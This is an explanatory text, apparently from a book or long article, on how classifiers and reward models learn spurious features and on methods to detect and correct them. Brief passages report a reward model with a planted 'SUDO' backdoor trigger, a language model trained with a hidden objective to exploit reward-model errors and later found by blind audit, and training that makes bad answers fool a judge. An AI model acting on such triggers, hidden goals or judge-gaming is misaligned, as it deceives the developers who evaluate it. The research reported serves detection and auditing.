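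In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) found this problem in a network trained on images with eight spurious features. Changing one feature rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers detected none of the features in three of five runs, while measuring changes in score detected all eight.

The editing can also affect the result, since a pasted bird may have odd edges. A tester should therefore also paste each bird onto a different background of the same kind, as a placebo. In one of Alavi's experiments, a procedure that compared edits only with minor pixel changes wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos. Comparing edits with placebos instead reduced the false alarms to zero.

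The tester needs some edits that should change the answer to expose the last learner in the table. A contrast set combines these with edits that should leave the answer the same. A set that starts from a gull over the sea might add a gull in a wood, a wren over the sea and a wren in a wood. A learner passes only by getting all four right. The background rule and a learner that always answers "seabird" both fail, because each gets only two right in every set.

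### Balancing and reweighting

A developer who knows which feature is spurious can also correct for it in training. Reweighting counts each of the five mismatched photographs 19 times as much as an ordinary one, so that each group counts as 95 photographs. At the start of training, the upward and downward pushes on the background weight then cancel, while every photograph still pushes the bird weight up. Discarding 90 of the ordinary photographs also balances the groups, but leaves only 10 to learn from.

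Reweighting keeps all the photographs but makes the result depend heavily on five of them. By a standard formula for weighted averages, the 100 photographs are about as informative as 19 equally weighted ones (190² / 1,900). A labelling mistake on one of the five counts 19 times. If raters follow the background on most mismatched photographs, reweighting will strengthen the wrong concept. A large network may also memorize the five, and they will then produce almost no error to learn from, whatever their weight.

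Another method, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared it with standard training and with retraining only the last layer on balanced groups, using the same pretrained network each time. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs (hair colour) |
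|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4%, 96.0% | 31.1%, 95.4% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 78.7%, 90.8% | 90.6%, 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 81.3%, 88.1% | 89.2%, 91.8% |

Both corrections lowered average accuracy, by between 3.5 and 8 percentage points.

Training on counterfactual edits can work better than balancing when the edits are exact. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two spurious features, the background and a watermark. Training on edited images raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%, while the best of three methods that used group labels reached 89.6%. Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts, so exact edits were possible. On the celebrity photographs, an automatic image editor had to make the changes, and worst-group accuracy was no better than with standard training (42.8% against 44.8%). Retraining the last layer with group labels reached 89.9%.

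### Corrections for reward models

Text is easier to edit than photographs, but it is harder to be sure that an edit leaves quality unchanged. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used simple rules to remove formatting, repetition, unnecessary length and an overconfident tone from preferred responses. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited version against the same rejected response. If the original leads by 2 points but the version without headings leads by only 1.4, the difference of 0.6 reduces that pair's training weight from 1 to 0.4. The weight falls further if the edit reverses the preference, but never below 0.1.

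They tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard items pair a better response in a plain style with a worse one in a more impressive style. On these items, a reward model with 4 billion parameters improved from 41.3% to 50.0%, and one with 8 billion improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model went from usually scoring the worse response higher to performing at chance. Scores on easy items hardly changed, and training took 12% to 13% more computation.

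The timing of the test also mattered. When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on hard items, less than with no correction. It had not yet learned which features to rely on, so its responses to the edits predicted its later errors poorly.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise a reward model when its scores correlate with certain features. They measure length and variety of vocabulary directly and ask GPT-4o to rate other features, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. The reward model's scores then had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Its overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 71.0%, against 70.1% for the best competing model. On hard items its accuracy was 46.9%, while one competitor reached 53.0%.

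A correlation of zero can also be the wrong target. In the condolence letter example, kindness and length have a correlation of 0.6, so a model that scores letters by kindness alone will give longer letters higher scores on average. To make its scores uncorrelated with length, the model would have to give length a weight of −0.6 for every 1 it gives kindness, which would mark down letters for being long. The features that GPT-4o rated also included creativity and helpfulness, which users may want.

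Both methods need a list of suspected features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method designed to work without one. CausalRM splits a reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. A second predictor predicts the human preference from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. Information about quality should therefore collect in the part used for scoring.

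The researchers tested CausalRM by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it equally often to both. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with one trained on unaltered data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. On unfamiliar mathematics datasets, CausalRM averaged 85.6% accuracy and the ordinary model averaged 83.0%. CausalRM did slightly worse on a few test sets, including the MATH benchmark (58.4% against 60.2%).

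These results are encouraging, but the method still learns from the same human choices. If a spurious feature helps predict those choices, the loss rewards the model for keeping it in the part used for scoring. Limiting how much information that part can hold may remove some spurious features, but it can't identify which features the developer considers irrelevant.

### Looking for a feature nobody suspects

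Training data alone can't generally show which feature is spurious. Alavi cites a proof that two worlds can produce identical training data even though different features remain reliable in each. Searching for an unsuspected feature therefore requires an extra assumption or information from outside the training set.

A model's mistakes on held-out examples can help show which concept it learned. If a network follows the background, its errors are all mismatched photographs, and someone who compares them may notice this. Alavi automated the comparison. One AI model captions the images that a network got wrong or nearly wrong, and those it classified confidently and correctly. Another proposes features that differ between the two sets, and the procedure tests each proposal with an edit.

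The procedure correctly identified the background as the spurious feature in Waterbirds and gender as the spurious feature in the hair-colour task. It was less successful at repairing the errors. When an automatic editor made the changes, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed inspection had changed the background. The search also needs mistakes to work from, so it cannot work if the held-out images contain no disagreement cases, as with the COVID-19 X-rays.

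Le (2025), in *Out of Spuriousity*, uses clusters inside a trained network to look for a smaller network within it that no longer separates images of the same class by their spurious feature. The method requires no labels for that feature, and its worst-group accuracy is competitive with that of methods that require them.

#### Pruning difficult examples

A developer can also delete the examples that seem most likely to teach the wrong concept. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 training images of one class, only 0.2% of the training set, and then added the same line to test images of another class. The network misclassified nearly all of these test images when the 100 training images were the hardest ones, but almost none when they were easy ones. The network seems to learn the line mostly from images whose real content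 is difficult for it.

One possible remedy is to measure each example's error early in training and remove the few with the highest error from every class. This doesn't require knowing what the spurious feature is. In a task where 10% of the men in the training photographs wore glasses and none of the women did, this method improved accuracy on women with glasses.

Pruning the hardest examples fails when the spurious pattern is strong. Once a network has learned the background, the five mismatched bird photographs are its hardest examples, so pruning them would remove every case in which the bird and background disagree. For Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and pruned difficult examples only among the photographs with matching backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe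 (2025) also found in *DROP* that existing pruning methods, which developers mostly use to save computation, can produce highly biased classifiers.

Examples containing a spurious pattern have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes networks that had learned a rare spurious pattern. The researchers removed every example containing it and trained the networks further, for as long as the first time, but the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

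#### Asking people what went wrong

People can sometimes name an error that would take many labels to correct. Lee and colleagues showed 26 non-experts images from one class, with those a classifier had got right next to those it had got wrong. Participants completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." A model that matches text to images then split the training images into two groups by how well they fitted the description, and the researchers retrained the classifier to do well on both groups.

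Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. With each person's best description, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.8% on Waterbirds, up from 63.4%, and 83.7% on the celebrity photographs, up from 31.1%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. Both gains somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose each person's best description by its worst-group accuracy, which a user without group labels couldn't calculate. On the celebrity photographs, balancing blond and non-blond images raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8% without any description.

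The method also found errors that nobody had reported. Participants noticed that the hair-colour classifier often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" people. In ImageNet, the researchers found 31 groups of difficult images. One group was sliding doors on cars, which the classifier got wrong because most sliding doors in the training images were in buildings. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 groups from 21.1% to 28.7% but lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

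An automatic method did worse on a sample of the same classes. For images of bighorn sheep, it suggested "goat", which describes the animal rather than the source of the error. Some human descriptions were too vague to use, and some people noticed only large, obvious objects. The approach can't help with failures that people can't see or describe.

### Looking inside the model

Individual units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the units' activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this technique to study reward models that reverse a correct preference after a change that should make no difference. The researchers paraphrased responses, added phrases such as "This response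 is helpful and safe", and tested a model deliberately trained to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained "SUDO".

They then trained classifiers to tell altered pairs from unaltered ones. For one leading reward model, a classifier using raw activations recognised paraphrased pairs with 50.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while one using the autoencoder's features reached 94.6%. For the model with the planted trigger, the figures were 54.3% and 92.7%.

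Repair was less reliable. For the same leading model, a learned correction restored the right preference in 81.3% of pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of paraphrased pairs. Suppressing the suspicious features restored it in 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs, but lowered the model's score on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%. The same suppression lowered another model's score from 83.0% to 59.6%.

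The researchers knew what they had changed and trained the classifiers on examples of each change. Their results therefore show that reward models contain information that can be used to detect these errors, but not that an investigator could find an error nobody had thought of. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal unknown errors in image classifiers in 2022. They planted spurious features and applied three common types of explanation, including maps of the regions that most affect an answer. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a model relied on a spurious feature when it did not.

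In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Because the audit was blind, it tested the investigators as well as their tools, which makes it better evidence than a test in which the researchers know the answer. But it covered only one planted flaw, and the training data included documents describing the reward models' errors. A developer whose raters had favoured long answers would have no such documents.

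### Letting the learner choose its evidence

A learner that can choose which photographs to have labelled may need far fewer labels. The Bayesian learner received labelled photographs at random and needed about 140 to see seven disagreement cases, the photographs on which the two rules differ, because these made up 5% of the total. A learner that can pick out the disagreement cases needs only seven labels. If they made up 1% of photographs, the random learner would need about 700.

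To choose these photographs, the learner must already be considering both rules. One approach is to train several models and ask for labels where their predictions differ. This would have failed in the experiment with digits and vehicles, where four different networks all relied on the digits. Another is to ask for labels on the examples a single model is least certain about, but these may not include the cases where the two rules give different labels.

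Pretraining seems to help models choose informative examples to have labelled. In 2022, Alex Tamkin and colleagues compared labelling random examples with labelling the ones the model was least certain about. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they could choose, and they tended to choose cases such as objects against unusual backgrounds. Models without pretraining did no better than with random examples, or did worse.

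People benefit from choosing their own examples in some tasks too. Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis reported in 2014 that people who selected their own examples learned a one-feature rule better than people who saw the same examples without choosing them. Choosing gave little or no advantage when the rule combined two features. It also doesn't help people who keep picking cases that fit their guess, as most of Wason's students did.

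Getting the information needed to correct a wrong concept can require someone to accept a loss. Suppose the bank that rejects everyone with an irregular income lends to 20 randomly chosen applicants from the 500 it rejects each month. About ten repay, earning the bank 1 unit each, and ten default, costing it 3 each, so the experiment loses about 20 units. The bank then learns from its records that the borrowers who repaid had long credit histories. Correcting its rule earns the bank an extra 250 units every month.

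The same experiment would be a bad investment if only 1% of the rejected applicants would repay. The bank would lose about 59 units on average and have an 82% chance of finding no good borrower. Even perfect knowledge would be worth only 5 units a month. In medicine, a trial may injure a patient, and later gains to other patients do not necessarily justify that injury. Safer sources of evidence, such as the choices of someone with a different rule in the bee game, are more attractive in these cases.

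### How one correction can worsen another error

Removing one spurious feature can increase the errors caused by another, an effect that researchers call Whac-a-Mole. Alavi explains it with a simplified learner that adds the evidence from each feature into a score. A feature that is right with probability p adds ln(p / (1 − p)) to the score when it points to the right answer and subtracts the same amount when it misleads.

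Suppose the bird's visible shape indicates the right label 85% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. These cues contribute 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20 to the score, respectively. The table gives the score for the right answer when the bird's shape is informative. A negative score means an error.

| Photograph | No correction | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and watermark both help | 6.88 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
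| Only the background misleads | 0.99 | 3.93 | 1.73 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2.48 | −0.46 | 1.73 |
| Both mislead | −3.41 | −0.46 | 1.73 |

Before the correction, a helpful background outweighed a misleading watermark. Without the background, the watermark determines the answer, and the learner misclassifies a whole group of photographs that it used to classify correctly. Yet the worst score in the table has improved from −3.41 to −0.46. Alavi proved that in this model, removing further spurious features never reduces worst-group accuracy, even when it harms other groups.

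Real networks behaved similarly. In the photographs with watermarks, removing the background's influence raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. The drop was much larger in the experiment with eight spurious features. Correcting four of them reduced accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading. A tester who checked only the four corrected features would have missed this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes common evaluations for the same reason: they can show that a model avoids known spurious features without showing that it uses the right ones.

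Faulty edits can also teach the network to ignore the bird. This happens if an editor accidentally replaces a gull with a wren but keeps the label "seabird". In Alavi's photographs, making 5% of the edits faulty cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when training corrected only the background. The theory first predicted that training could tolerate 10%. After seeing the failure, Alavi adjusted it for the unequal numbers of seabirds and land birds, which lowered the limit to 3%. Automatic checking may not keep errors that low. In a related experiment, an editing network learned to paint over the object itself, and the AI model checking its work accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

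Corrections that depend on a judge of edits, ties or trusted labels work only as well as the judge can tell good examples from ones that merely seem good. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are good, 35 are plainly bad and 5 seem good but aren't. A judge approves 57 of the good answers and rejects all the plainly bad ones, but rejects only one of the 5 that seem good. The judge is right about 93 of the 100 answers, and 57 of the 61 it approves are good.

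Suppose that training against this judge turns the 35 plainly bad answers into bad answers that look good. The judge then approves 57 good answers and 32 bad ones. A replacement that approves 99% of good answers would score higher on the original 100, but would still approve the same 32 bad answers. A replacement that caught 80% of the bad answers that look good would approve only 8 bad ones.
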